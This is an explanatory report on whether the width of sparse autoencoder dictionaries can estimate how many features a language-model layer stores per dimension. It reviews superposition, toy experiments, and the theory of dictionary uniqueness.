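# Can the width of a sparse dictionary tell us how many features a layer stores per dimension?

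## What is counted when people speak of features per dimension?

A language model is a neural network that reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in layers. For each token, a layer produces a list of numbers called the activation vector, whose length d is the dimension of the layer. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studies two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, whose vectors between layers have 512 and 1,024 entries. The features-per-dimension ratio is the number of features F that a layer represents, divided by d. Although d is easy to look up, F is hard to determine, partly because nobody has a list of a trained network's features to count, and partly because researchers use the word "feature" for several different things.

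As a first approximation, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French or the token belonging to a surname. If every feature had its own neuron (one entry of the activation vector), counting would be easy and F could not exceed d. Language models mostly do not work this way. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One possible explanation is that the layer represents more features than it has neurons, but mixed neurons alone are weak evidence for this. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a layer stores two features at right angles, rotating both directions by 45° makes each neuron respond to both features, although there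 are still only two features in two dimensions.

### Storing more features than dimensions

Most of this literature assumes an additive model of the activation vector:

x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_F w_F

Each wᵢ is a fixed direction in the layer's d-dimensional space, and fᵢ is the value of feature i on the current token, which is zero when the feature is absent. The model may be wrong for some features, such as those that vary continuously along a curve, like the day of the week.

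One can read feature i back by taking the dot product of x with wᵢ, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If the directions have length 1, this gives fᵢ plus a contribution fⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ), called interference, from every other feature j that is present. Interference is zero when the directions are all at right angles, but a d-dimensional space has at most d such directions. A layer that stores more features than it has dimensions (F > d) therefore has to use overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

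Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced superposition in networks small enough to inspect. They trained a network to compress five artificial features into a two-dimensional vector and then rebuild all five values from it. To rebuild them, the network takes the vector's dot product with each feature's direction, adds a constant (a bias) and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. When every feature was present on every input, the network stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

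In the pentagon, features 1 to 5 point to the corners in order, with neighbours 72° apart. If only feature 1 is present, with value 1, the dot products are 1 for feature 1 itself, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the two far corners. The ReLU removes the negative readings, a negative bias removes the 0.31s, and slightly longer directions bring the correct reading back up to 1, so recovery is exact. If features 1 and 3 are both present with value 1, their sum points at corner 2 and equals the vector that feature 2 alone would produce at a value of 0.62. No method of reading the vector can distinguish these two cases.

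Storing the extra features causes these collisions, and how often they happen depends on how sparse the features are. If each of the five features is independently present on 10% of inputs, two or more occur together on about 8% of inputs. If each is present on half of inputs, two or more occur together on 81%. When features are rare, occasional collisions cause less error than dropping three features altogether.

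The pentagon has a ratio of 2.5 and the network trained on dense features has a ratio of 1, although both have two dimensions and the same five features available. The ratio therefore depends on the data as well as on the layer. It is still a more natural quantity than the raw count. In a larger experiment, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features the network learned. They plotted the inverse, dimensions per feature, which stayed at one half over a wide range of sparsity because the network stored features in opposite pairs.

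The maximum ratio is less clear. The number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with d, which suggests an enormous capacity. Elhage and colleagues also borrow a stricter limit from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements. Under this limit, the number of recoverable features at a fixed sparsity grows only in proportion to d. If p is the share of inputs on which a feature is present, the ratio is at most 1/(p ln(1/p)), up to an unspecified constant. That expression is about 4 for p = 0.1 and about 145 for p = 0.001, and many features of text are far rarer than one token in a thousand.

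### Why anyone wants the number

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira et al., 2025) uses the ratio to measure superposition, defining the degree of superposition as the number of effective features per neuron. Each feature could still have its own dimension at a ratio of 1, but the network has to tolerate interference above that.

F is also the number of features in a complete list. Elhage and colleagues argue that a researcher who could list every feature of a model could make safety claims that are otherwise out of reach, for example that no feature of a certain type takes part in a certain computation. A list that may be incomplete does not support such a claim, so the researcher needs to know F. They concede that, once features share dimensions, it is "no longer easy to know how many features you have to enumerate", and they speculate that there might be a thousand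 or more times as many features as dimensions. For a layer of 512 dimensions, a ratio of 10 means 5,120 features and a ratio of 1,000 means 512,000.

In the toy models, F comes more or less directly from the weights. A feature's direction vector has length close to 1 if the model stores the feature and close to 0 if it drops it, so the squared lengths sum to roughly the number of stored features. This calculation requires the matrix of feature directions, which, as Bereska and colleagues note, nobody has for a real network. Researchers usually estimate those directions by training a sparse autoencoder.

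### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, which researchers train on the activation vectors of a first network that has already finished learning. It has a single hidden layer of N units, the latents. The encoder multiplies the activation vector x by an N × d matrix and adds a bias, which gives one number per latent. An activation function then sets most of these numbers to zero; those that survive are the latent activations zᵢ. The decoder holds one direction vᵢ for each latent and adds the directions up in proportion to the activations:

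x̂ = b + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + z_N v_N

Here b is a constant vector and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training adjusts the matrices and biases to reduce a loss, which Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write in the general form

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (a penalty on activations that are not sparse)

The first term is the squared error, and its average over many tokens is the reconstruction loss. The coefficient λ sets the trade-off between this error and the sparsity of the activations. Training must encourage sparsity in some way because, with more latents than dimensions, there are generally infinitely many ways to write x exactly as a weighted sum of the decoder directions, and the squared error alone doesn't favor any of them. The equation for x̂ has the same form as the additive model, with latents in place of features,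 and researchers who use the method hope that training will make the latents match the features.

Researchers have imposed sparsity in two main ways. One is the L1 penalty, which Bricken and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues both used, and which is proportional to the sum of the sizes of the activations. It is an imperfect substitute for the number of active latents, which gradient-based training cannot reduce directly. Suppose a latent has a direction of length 1 and its activation z should equal a. Minimising (a − z)² + λz gives z = a − λ/2, so the penalty pulls the activation below its correct value. The autoencoder could also halve the penalty without changing its output, by halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction. Cunningham and colleagues prevent this by fixing the lengths of the directions.

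The alternative to an L1 penalty is TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) use in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They keep the k largest activations for each token, set the rest to zero and train on the squared error alone. The researcher therefore chooses the number of active latents in advance, whereas with L1 that number results from training and depends on λ. At 32,768 latents, TopK gave lower error than a ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty at the same level of sparsity. Two dictionaries of equal width on the same layer can therefore reach different losses because their designers enforced sparsity differently.

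The width of a dictionary, N, is its number of latents, and its expansion factor is N/d. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input, which under TopK is k. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries on a layer of 512 neurons with expansion factors from 1 (512 latents) to 256 (131,072 latents), and did most of their detailed analysis on one with 4,096 latents. They chose these widths before training, so none of them is a finding about the layer.

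Some of the latents may be dead, meaning that they never, or almost never, activate. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without activation. They cite an autoencoder that Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive. In their own runs without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died. This is probably a training problem, at least in large part, rather than a sign that the dictionary had run out of features to find, since initializing the encoder differently and adding a loss term reduced the share to 7% in an autoencoder with 16 million latents, trained on GPT-4. Anyone who uses width as a count therefore has to say whether it includes dead latents, and the number of live ones depends on how the autoencoder was trained.

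### Three meanings of "feature"

"Feature" can refer to a cause that generates the data, a direction the network uses, or a latent in the dictionary. Dictionary width counts only latents, including dead ones. The central question about the method is whether that count also measures the number of causes or the number of directions in use.

The number of causes and the number of directions can differ even in the toy experiment. Five causes generate the data at every level of sparsity, but the network stores two, four or five of them, depending on the sparsity. In real text, the causes would be the languages, people, subjects and conventions that determine what appears on the page, and a small model presumably does not store most of them.

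Cunningham and colleagues use separate notation for directions and latents. They assume an unknown set of network features and aim for a dictionary in which every network feature has a latent close to it. A dictionary could meet this condition and still contain any number of other latents that match no network feature.

Individual latents can pass quite demanding tests. Bricken and colleagues examined one that fires mainly on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active. An autoencoder is trained only on activation vectors, so it could pick up patterns in the text that the network never uses. To check whether the network uses this latent, they subtracted its contribution from the layer, and the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. They also found a very similar latent (activation correlation of 0.91) in a second model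 that differed from the first only in its random initialization. This second result is harder to interpret because both models learned from the same text, so the similarity may reflect patterns in that text as much as how networks store them.

The same example shows why a dictionary can have good latents without giving a good count of features. The dictionary had at least three other latents for Arabic and related scripts. One fired on the prefix "al-", where the main latent did not, and another fired on the first token of characters that the model splits in two. The dictionary therefore has at least four latents for what a person listing properties of the text might well count as one. The subtraction test confirms that the network uses the main latent's direction, but it does not show how many separate things the network represents about Arabic script.

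A high evaluation score also does not show that an autoencoder's directions were determined mainly by the network. Shi and colleagues report a 2026 result by Korznikov and colleagues, who constrained autoencoders so that their directions barely moved from a random starting point. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

Some of the disagreement comes from the definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. If a feature is any function of the input, then "cat", "car" and "cat plus car" all qualify and the count has no limit. If it is a property that humans understand, the count leaves out anything a network has learned that people don't yet understand. They preferred a third definition, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admitted that it is slightly circular.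 This definition is the most promising of the three for counting, but it makes the count depend on a network that nobody has trained.

According to Leask and colleagues, a dictionary's latents count as the features only if the set is unique, with no equally good alternative; complete, with nothing missing; and atomic, with no latent divisible into smaller ones. They call such units canonical. Earlier researchers had conjectured that a sufficiently wide dictionary might find them, in which case the number of latents would be F. The best-known reason for doubt is feature splitting, in which a wider dictionary replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones, so the count rises although the layer has not changed.

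## How is dictionary width turned into a feature count?

Because designers choose the width of each dictionary in advance, a researcher who wants a count has to train several dictionaries and look for a width beyond which extra latents stop helping. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. Collect activation vectors from one layer, usually millions of them.
2. Train sparse autoencoders of increasing width on these vectors, for example with 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 latents.
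3. For each width, measure something that should improve as long as features are missing from the dictionary. Two candidates are the reconstruction loss and the agreement between dictionaries, meaning how closely the latents of one resemble the latents of another.
4. Find the width N* at which the improvement stops. Take N* as the estimate of F, and N*/d as the features-per-dimension ratio.

If a layer has 512 dimensions and the improvement stops at 4,096 latents, the estimate is 4,096 features, or 8 per dimension.

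The argument assumes the additive model of the activation vector. Suppose the layer has exactly F features. A dictionary with fewer than F latents has to leave some features out or blend several into one direction. Each added latent can represent a missing feature or separate a blended one until the width reaches F. Beyond that, surplus latents should either stop activating or duplicate existing ones.

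### What the inference assumes

This argument needs four premises:

- The features are finite in number, each has a fixed direction, and only a few are present on any one input.
- Training finds the best dictionary, and the directions in the best dictionary are the feature directions. The loss contains only an error term and a sparsity term, so the match with features is an additional assumption.
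- Each feature gets exactly one latent. This is stronger than the aim of Cunningham and colleagues, because duplicates and latents that match nothing would both inflate a count.
- The stopping point is visible, meaning that the measured quantity changes sharply enough at N = F for someone who does not know F to notice.

An early experiment gave reason to worry about visibility. When Cunningham and colleagues varied the strength of the sparsity penalty, the trade-off between L0 and error changed smoothly, with no bump or knee. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose the activations, but said that confirming it would take many more experiments. Because they varied the penalty rather than the width, the result bears only indirectly on step 4.

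### A test with known features

Nobody can check these premises directly on a language model, because F is unknown. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge therefore began with artificial data in their interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022). They drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space and treated these as the true features, so there were two features per dimension. Each activation vector was a sum of about five of these directions on average, with weights between 0 and 1. To make the data more like a real network's, they made some features more common than others and some likely to occur together.

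They then trained autoencoders with an L1 penalty on these vectors and compared the decoder directions with the true ones. Their score is the mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS):

MMCS = (1/F) · Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(wᵢ, vⱼ)

Here wᵢ is the direction of true feature i and vⱼ is the decoder direction of latent j. The cosine of two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. The MMCS is calculated by finding each true feature's highest cosine with any latent, then averaging these values over all true features. If three features have highest cosines of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, the MMCS is 0.8.

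The score depends only on the latent that best matches each feature, so a dictionary can score 1 and still contain thousands of duplicate or irrelevant latents. It is also an average, so a middling score could mean that every feature has a mediocre match or that some have excellent matches and the rest have none.

The method worked well by this score. At the right width, recovery was good for penalty strengths from about 0.03 to 0.3. With the penalty fixed at 0.1, dictionaries between one and eight times the true width recovered the features almost completely, and the score declined only slowly beyond that. This tolerance helps people who want to find features, since they can choose a generous width, but it makes the method less useful for counting them. Widths from 512 to 4,096 all gave nearly complete recovery, and reading those widths as counts would put the ratio anywhere from 2 to 16.

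The Conjecture team therefore looked for signals of the right width that they could measure without knowing the true features. They rejected reconstruction loss on its own, because autoencoders with too weak a penalty reached low loss but recovered the features poorly. They tried three other signals.

The most successful sign of the right width was the appearance of dead latents. They almost never occurred in dictionaries with 512 or fewer latents but began to appear in wider ones. However, too strong a penalty also produced them, so their onset marks the right width only if the penalty is about right. The widest dictionary that had no dead latents under the strongest penalty was within the region of best recovery.

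Another signal was how the reconstruction loss changed as the team raised the penalty. The loss stayed nearly flat over some range and then jumped, and recovery was good in that flat range. The team found it harder to read the right width from this pattern and dropped the method the following year.

The remaining signal was agreement between dictionaries, measured by computing the MMCS with a smaller dictionary's latents in place of the true features and a larger dictionary's latents as the candidate matches. If two dictionaries trained from different random starting points contain the same directions, both have probably found the true ones. The team expected agreement to peak when the smaller dictionary has the right width, and reported that it did. But a dictionary that is too small might learn the most common features exactly and omit the rest, and would then agree very well with every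 larger dictionary. In the report's own plot, agreement appears to peak at half the true width, which would give a count of 256 features instead of the correct 512.

*[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (2023) reproduced, with independent code, the results on recovery, dead latents and agreement, so the basic finding on artificial data looks solid. The three signals have been tested less, because the team devised them on data for which they already knew the answer.

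### From artificial data to a language model

The team next applied the same signals to a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters, which they had trained on Wikipedia. Each layer passes on a vector of 256 numbers, called the residual stream, and contains a block of 1,024 neurons, called the MLP. The team trained their autoencoders on the activations of the second layer's MLP neurons.

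None of the dictionaries had dead latents, even the largest, which had 102,400 latents in total. If dead latents appear once the width exceeds the number of features, the layer must have more than 102,400 features. The team reported this as more than 400 features per residual dimension. But the vectors they decomposed had 1,024 entries, so the layer they studied would have more than 100 features per dimension.

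The other two signals did not support the figure. The loss fell sharply at around 1,000 latents and had a flat region at around 32,000, without the peaks seen in the artificial data. Agreement between dictionaries never rose above about 0.4. The team called their evidence "very weak" and "tentative", and suggested that noise in the activations might explain the missing dead latents.

In a later comment on the Conjecture report, one of its authors wrote that the autoencoders were probably undertrained and regretted giving a specific number. The author also said that the team had mistakenly divided the L1 penalty in the loss by the number of latents. At the same nominal setting, the penalty was therefore a hundred times weaker for a dictionary with 102,400 latents than for one with 1,024. Strong penalties are one cause of dead latents, so this may partly explain why the widest dictionaries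 had none, although the team did try a range of settings. The figure of 102,400 is best treated as the largest width they tried.

The same team repeated the exercise on a much smaller model, with 64 neurons per MLP, in *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report* (2023). This time the plots for the language model looked more like those for artificial data, and the team "very, very tentatively" estimated 512 to 1,024 features, or 8 to 16 per dimension. The two layers could have different ratios, but the team blamed the earlier mismatch on severe undertraining. They also labelled a subset of the features and estimated from it that about 600 had an easily described meaning.

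The labels raise doubts about the premise that each latent represents one feature. In *Minor sparse coding update*, the slides for this follow-up, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge list a random sample of 31 latents. They mark six as responding, or possibly responding, to several unrelated things, and one as possibly dead. At least two others concern the word "score", one for upvotes and one for scientific or musical scores. Counting the latents in this dictionary would therefore treat some blends of features as single features and perhaps count some features twice.

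A separate team trained autoencoders on a model with 128 neurons per MLP and looked at each latent's similarity score instead of the average. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* (2023) reports that the scores fell into two groups. Some latents had a nearly identical partner in a larger dictionary. The best matches for the others had cosines of about 0.25 to 0.4, the range random directions would produce.

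Most latents in a dictionary of 512 had a nearly identical partner, but most in a dictionary of 2,048 did not, and many of the unmatched ones never activated. The wider dictionary still had more well-matched latents in total. The same scores therefore lead to different feature counts: average agreement favours the narrower dictionary, while the number of well-matched latents was still rising at the largest width compared. Longer training raised the agreement, but so slowly that the team could not tell whether it would ever be complete.

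### When reconstruction succeeds and recovery fails

In one experiment, Plascencia (2026) found that training can fail to find features even when they are finite, fixed and sparse (*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*). Earlier experiments on artificial data in 2022 had suggested that training finds the right directions under these conditions. The "phase diagram" maps what training produces at each combination of settings.

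Plascencia drew 256 random feature directions in 64 dimensions, so the true ratio was 4 features per dimension. Each feature was present on one input in 32, so an average input contained eight. Feature values were between 1 and 2, with no added noise. In some settings, certain features occurred only when a partner was also present, which made them rarer. The autoencoders used a ReLU and an L1 penalty and had either 256 latents, the true number of features, or 512. The main experiment covered ten combinations of penalty, pairing and width, with 20 random starting points each, for 200 runs in total. Only one combination used 512 latents.

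The test of recovery was stricter than MMCS. A feature counted as matched only if it had a latent of its own with a cosine of at least 0.95 (an angle of at most about 18°). None of the 200 runs matched all 256 features. In the best combination, runs matched 3.6% of the features on average, or about nine, and in six of the ten combinations the average rounded to zero. The median feature's best cosine was between 0.47 and 0.73 depending on the combination, so even a considerably looser threshold would have left most features unmatched.

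Reconstruction was still almost perfect, so a researcher who looked only at the loss would have concluded that the dictionaries were excellent. The average squared error was at most about 0.01, while the average squared length of the vectors was roughly 10 to 19, depending on how many features were paired.

The autoencoders achieved this by using many latents at once. Between about 75 and 123 latents were active on an average input, counting every activation above a tiny threshold, although at most about eight features were present. With more active latents than the space has dimensions, an autoencoder can rebuild a vector accurately without using any of the true directions. Because the dictionaries combined very low loss with a very high L0, the study does not test whether a dictionary with low loss and the correct L0 could still have the wrong directions. Researchers with a real layer could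 notice that L0 exceeded d, but they would not know what L0 should be.

At one setting of the penalty and the pairing, doubling the width from 256 to 512, twice the number of features, raised the matched share from 0.1% to 3.6% and the median best cosine from 0.57 to 0.71. Only the wider dictionary had features with two latents within the threshold, which happened in 5 of its 20 runs. The extra width therefore improved recovery but weakened the correspondence between latents and features that a count depends on.

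Plascencia checked some simpler explanations. For the combination with the highest median cosine, doubling the training length raised that median only from 0.727 to 0.729. Training on small random batches, as most researchers do, gave about the same value. Plascencia then used this faster method to train 3,300 more autoencoders over a full grid of settings with 128, 256 and 512 latents. None recovered all the features, which was impossible with 128 latents, and the best average recovery was 4.6%. This result came from data without any pairing, so dependence between features does not explain the failure.

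The two experiments on artificial data differ in several ways at once:

| | Conjecture | Plascencia |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions (d) | 256 | 64 |
| True features (F) | 512 | 256 |
| True ratio (F/d) | 2 | 4 |
| Features present on an average input | about 5 | about 4 to 8 |
| Widths tried | below F to more than 8F | F and 2F (and F/2 in the larger grid) |
| Measure of recovery | average best cosine | share of features with their own latent at cosine 0.95 or more |
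| Result | almost complete from F to 8F | at most 3.6% in the main experiment |

The newer data are probably harder to decompose. Under the compressed-sensing limit of 1/(p ln(1/p)), the highest recoverable ratio is about 22 for the 2022 data and about 9 for Plascencia's data without pairing, up to the same unspecified constant. The true ratios of 2 and 4 are about 9% and 43% of these limits. Plascencia also used a single draw of feature directions and one plain type of autoencoder, without TopK or any method for reviving dead latents. The dictionaries never exceeded twice the true width, so one of eight times the true width might have succeeded. The experiment does not show that sparse autoencoders generally fail to recover features, and Plascencia explicitly declines to claim that recovery is impossible even on these data.

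### Which premises held

In both experiments, the features were, by construction, finite in number, fixed in direction and sparse in occurrence. Only one experiment succeeded, so those properties are not enough to infer a feature count from dictionary width. Even researchers who are confident that a language model's features are discrete and sparse would therefore need separate evidence that training had found them.

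In the 2022 data, training found directions close to the true ones over a broad range of penalties and widths, and dead latents began to appear near the right width, which gave a visible stopping point. It is less certain that each feature had exactly one live latent, because MMCS does not detect duplicates, a weakness that Conjecture's own write-up lists.

In Plascencia's runs, both training and the matching of latents to features fail, and neither failure is visible in the loss. Better optimization might not fully fix this. Plascencia cites a proof, from a research agenda by Lionel Levine, about two features, one of which occurs only when the other does. In that case, the dictionary with the lowest possible loss has the right number of latents, but one points in the wrong direction. One latent matches the more general feature, while the other matches the sum of the two features, scaled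 to length 1, rather than the more specific feature.

The width procedure as a whole could also give the correct count by chance. Someone who trained Plascencia's 256-latent dictionaries and stopped there because the loss was tiny would correctly report 256 features, even though the dictionaries contained almost none of them. If they had started at 512 latents, they would have seen a similarly tiny loss and reported 512 features.

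## Does the width needed for a given loss bound the number of features?

Plascencia's runs show that training can miss the features altogether. Even if training always found the best possible dictionary of each width, the smallest width that reaches a chosen loss would not, in general, be an upper or lower bound on the number of features, F. It would be an upper bound if every dictionary that reaches the loss had at least one latent per feature, so that a layer reconstructed well by 4,096 latents had at most 4,096 features. It would be a lower bound if the best dictionary never needed more latents than there are features. Each of these holds under extra conditions. Calculations below without a cited source are original to this report.

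### With no limit on L0, the width measures the dimension

A dictionary with 2d latents can rebuild every d-dimensional activation vector exactly, using two latents for each entry. For entry xᵢ, one latent computes ReLU(xᵢ) and points along the positive axis, while the other computes ReLU(−xᵢ) and points along the negative axis. If xᵢ is −3, the latents have values 0 and 3, and together they contribute −3. A layer of 512 dimensions therefore needs no more than 1,024 latents for a loss of zero, however many features it stores.

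If the activations stay within a known range, d latents are enough for zero loss. Each latent computes ReLU(xᵢ + B), where B is large enough to keep xᵢ + B above zero, and the decoder's constant vector subtracts B. Fewer than d latents cannot reach zero loss if the vectors vary in all d directions. Without a limit on L0, the width procedure therefore returns d for every such layer, which gives a ratio of 1.

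A one-dimensional example from Shi and colleagues shows that a loss of zero does not determine F. They store two features in a single number h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is 1 when present and 0 otherwise. The latents ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) reconstruct h exactly, but they would also do so if h were a single feature that takes positive and negative values. If there are two features, both latents are zero whenever the features occur together, so the reconstruction is perfect even though the latents do not show that either feature is present.

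About half of the 2d latents in these dictionaries are active on a typical input, so the dictionaries are far from sparse, but trained autoencoders do contain pieces of the construction. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) proves that under an L1 penalty, the best dictionary for one-dimensional data never needs more than two active latents, and that when it needs two, they point in opposite directions. The paper cites Sun and colleagues' finding that autoencoders trained on Gemma 2, an open language model from Google, learn opposite pairs of latents, each active on 10% to 50% of inputs.

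### With one active latent, the width measures the spread of the data

If only one latent can be active per input, the reconstruction is a single decoder direction multiplied by a number. With the best choice of number, the squared error is sin²θ times the activation vector's squared length, where θ is the angle between that vector and the decoder direction. A low error therefore requires every input to have a latent whose decoder direction points almost the same way as the activation vector.

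Suppose a layer has two dimensions and two features, one along each axis, and both features take positive and negative values. Its activation vectors can then point in any direction. If two latents can be active at once, the four latents of the construction above give zero error. If only one can be active and N latents are evenly spaced around the circle, a vector can be up to π/N radians from the nearest latent. Keeping the squared error to at most 1% for every vector requires sin(π/N) ≤ 0.1, so N must be at least 32. A limit of 10% requires 10 latents, a limit of 0.1% requires 100, and no finite number gives zero error.

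The reconstruction loss is an average, so the requirement could be an average error of 1%. If the vectors are spread evenly around the circle, 19 latents are enough to meet it, still many more than the two features. The width therefore does not give a lower bound on F.

The gap grows quickly with the dimension. On a sphere in d dimensions, each latent covers a cap of nearby directions, and the cap's share of the surface shrinks roughly as the error to the power d − 1 (here "error" means the square root of the squared-error share, so 0.1 for 1%). The number of latents must therefore grow roughly as

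N ≈ (c / error)^(d−1)

for some constant c. Comparing the area of one cap with the area of the whole sphere gives a minimum of 399 latents in three dimensions and nearly eight billion in ten, for a worst-case squared error of 1%. Ten features, one along each axis, are enough to produce data of this kind in ten dimensions.

The width a layer requires is thus a function N(error, L0), which falls as the permitted error or the permitted number of active latents rises. On the circle, a 1% error requires a width of 32 with one active latent and at most 4 with two. A width quoted at a given loss is hard to interpret without L0.

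An L1 penalty, which does not fix L0, can push a dictionary toward the one-latent extreme. Dorrell shows that if the dictionary is wide enough, the L1 objective has an optimal solution in which each data point uses a single latent that points directly at it. Points on the same ray from the decoder's constant vector can share a latent, and points very close to that vector need none. In this limit, the width measures the number of rays in the data. Composed latents, such as one for "blue square", and rows of latents along a continuous feature are milder forms of the same effect.

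### A lower bound if L0 is right

If the additive model holds exactly and each input contains at most k features, the smallest width that reaches any permitted error with at most k active latents is still a lower bound on the number of features, F. This is because a dictionary made of the F feature directions can reconstruct every vector with at most k active latents. The bound failed on the circle only because one latent had to represent two features.

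For a real layer, nobody knows the right value of k. The claim also assumes ideal latent activations, which a sparse autoencoder's simple encoder may not be able to compute, and this second problem is large enough to matter in practice. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and trained dictionaries with 3,200 latents. They set the target L0 to 20, the average number of features present.

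When some features were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder tested explained about 71% of the variance (the loss was about 29% of the loss from always predicting the average vector). The true dictionary, with ideal activations, would have explained all of it. Reaching 90% would have required better training, a different encoder, more active latents, or more latents than there were features. In the last case, the width would overstate F.

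At roughly the same loss, the four types also differed greatly in how many features they found. TopK recovered 43% of them, while JumpReLU (which learns an activation threshold for each latent), BatchTopK (which keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs) and Matryoshka (which trains a nested series of dictionaries) recovered between 7% and 9%. Width and L0 were also roughly equal, so the difference isn't explained by width, L0 or loss.

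The method of choosing active latents can also change the loss without improving recovery of the features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial data with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, including features that tend to occur together and features that occur only when a more general one is present. They trained dictionaries of 4,096 latents, deliberately fewer than the number of features, because they believe this is the usual situation in language models. One type, matching pursuit, repeatedly picks the latent that best fits what remains of the vector. It improved reconstruction by exploiting the overlap between feature directions, without learning the directions. Matryoshka dictionaries matched the true directions best despite relatively poor reconstruction. An encoder that fits the vectors better would therefore reach a target loss at a smaller width,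 but that width would not indicate how many features there are.

### Rare features hardly affect the loss

An accurate narrow dictionary does not put a ceiling on F either. Suppose that a layer stores 1,000 common features, each present on 1% of inputs, and 1,000,000 rare features, each present on one input in ten million. Every feature has value 1 when present, and interference is small enough to ignore. A feature's energy, meaning its average squared contribution to the activation vector, then equals the probability that it is present:

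| | Number of features | Probability of each | Total energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Rare | 1,000,000 | 0.0000001 | 0.1 |

The rare features hold 0.1 of a total of 10.1, or about 1%. A dictionary with one latent for each common feature explains the other 99%, although the layer stores 1,001,000 features. Its width underestimates the number of features by a factor of about a thousand, while its L0 of 10 is almost the same as the true average of 10.1 active features.

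Adding another thousand latents for rare features would lower the unexplained share from 0.990% to 0.989%. A plot of loss against width would therefore look flat from 1,000 latents onward, and the width procedure would stop there. Explaining 99.9% would take 900,000 latents. Raising the target from 99% to 99.9% therefore multiplies the estimated count by 900 for the same layer.

Looking for dead latents would not solve the problem. A latent that perfectly represented one of the rare features would have about a 37% chance of not activating for 10 million tokens, at which point Gao and colleagues would count it as dead. A layer with room for the common features might also be able to store the rare ones using few extra dimensions, if training favored storing them. In the compressed-sensing limit, the number of dimensions a feature requires is proportional to p ln(1/p). As a rough extension to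 features of unequal frequency, summing this expression over each group gives about 46 for the thousand common features and about 1.6 for the million rare ones.

The exact numbers are invented, but the effect doesn't depend on having a million features. In the data with unequal frequencies, Korznikov and colleagues drew each feature's probability from a range of about 3 in a million to about 6 in a hundred, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The rarest half of the features then holds less than 1% of the energy. As one would expect, the autoencoders recovered the most frequent features and left nearly all of the rare ones unmatched, even though the dictionaries had enough latents for every feature.

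### When the smallest width equals the number of features

The width does give the number of features under some conditions. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, assume that each vector is an exact sum of at most k directions from an unknown dictionary. They also require the spark condition, that no two different combinations of at most k features produce the same vector. The pentagon of five features in two dimensions fails this condition for k = 2, because features 1 and 3 can be combined to produce feature 2. When there are more features than dimensions, the condition requires the dimension d to be at least 2k.

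They prove that, given enough suitable samples, any other dictionary of the same width that rebuilds each sample exactly with at most k active directions must be the original, apart from the order and scaling of its directions. The features are therefore unique for that width, but the theorem does not determine how many there are, because it assumes the width in advance.

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, remove that assumption and allow for noise. Under their conditions, any dictionary that fits every sample closely enough with at most k active directions has at least F directions. Since the true dictionary has F directions and fits the samples, the smallest adequate width is exactly F. They require the following:

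- Each sample contains at most k features.
- The feature directions satisfy a version of the spark condition, which has to hold only for certain combinations of features that occur in the data.
- These combinations are varied enough to isolate each feature: every feature appears in the same number of them, and no other feature appears in all the same ones. Each combination also occurs in many samples, with generic values.
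- The error on every single sample is below a threshold that depends on the directions and the data.

The proof is simplest for k = 1. Each sample then lies along one feature direction, and one latent reconstructs it. With fewer latents than features, two features would have to share a latent, which could not point close to both. For larger k, there are only finitely many sets of k latents, so if a combination of k features occurs often enough, at least k of its samples must use the same set. Those samples determine the k-dimensional space that the features span, and the latents must span nearly the same space. Comparing the spaces of overlapping combinations then isolates the individual directions.

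The theorem is compatible with the rare-feature example because it requires the dictionary to fit every sample to within a permitted error. The example's dictionary of 1,000 latents explains 99% of the energy on average, but it misses a whole feature on roughly one input in ten, so it fails this requirement if the samples include the rare features. A dictionary can meet the requirement with fewer latents than features if the permitted error is large enough. For example, suppose two features at right angles, both of length 1, never occur together. A single latent halfway between them reconstructs each with an error of about 0.71.

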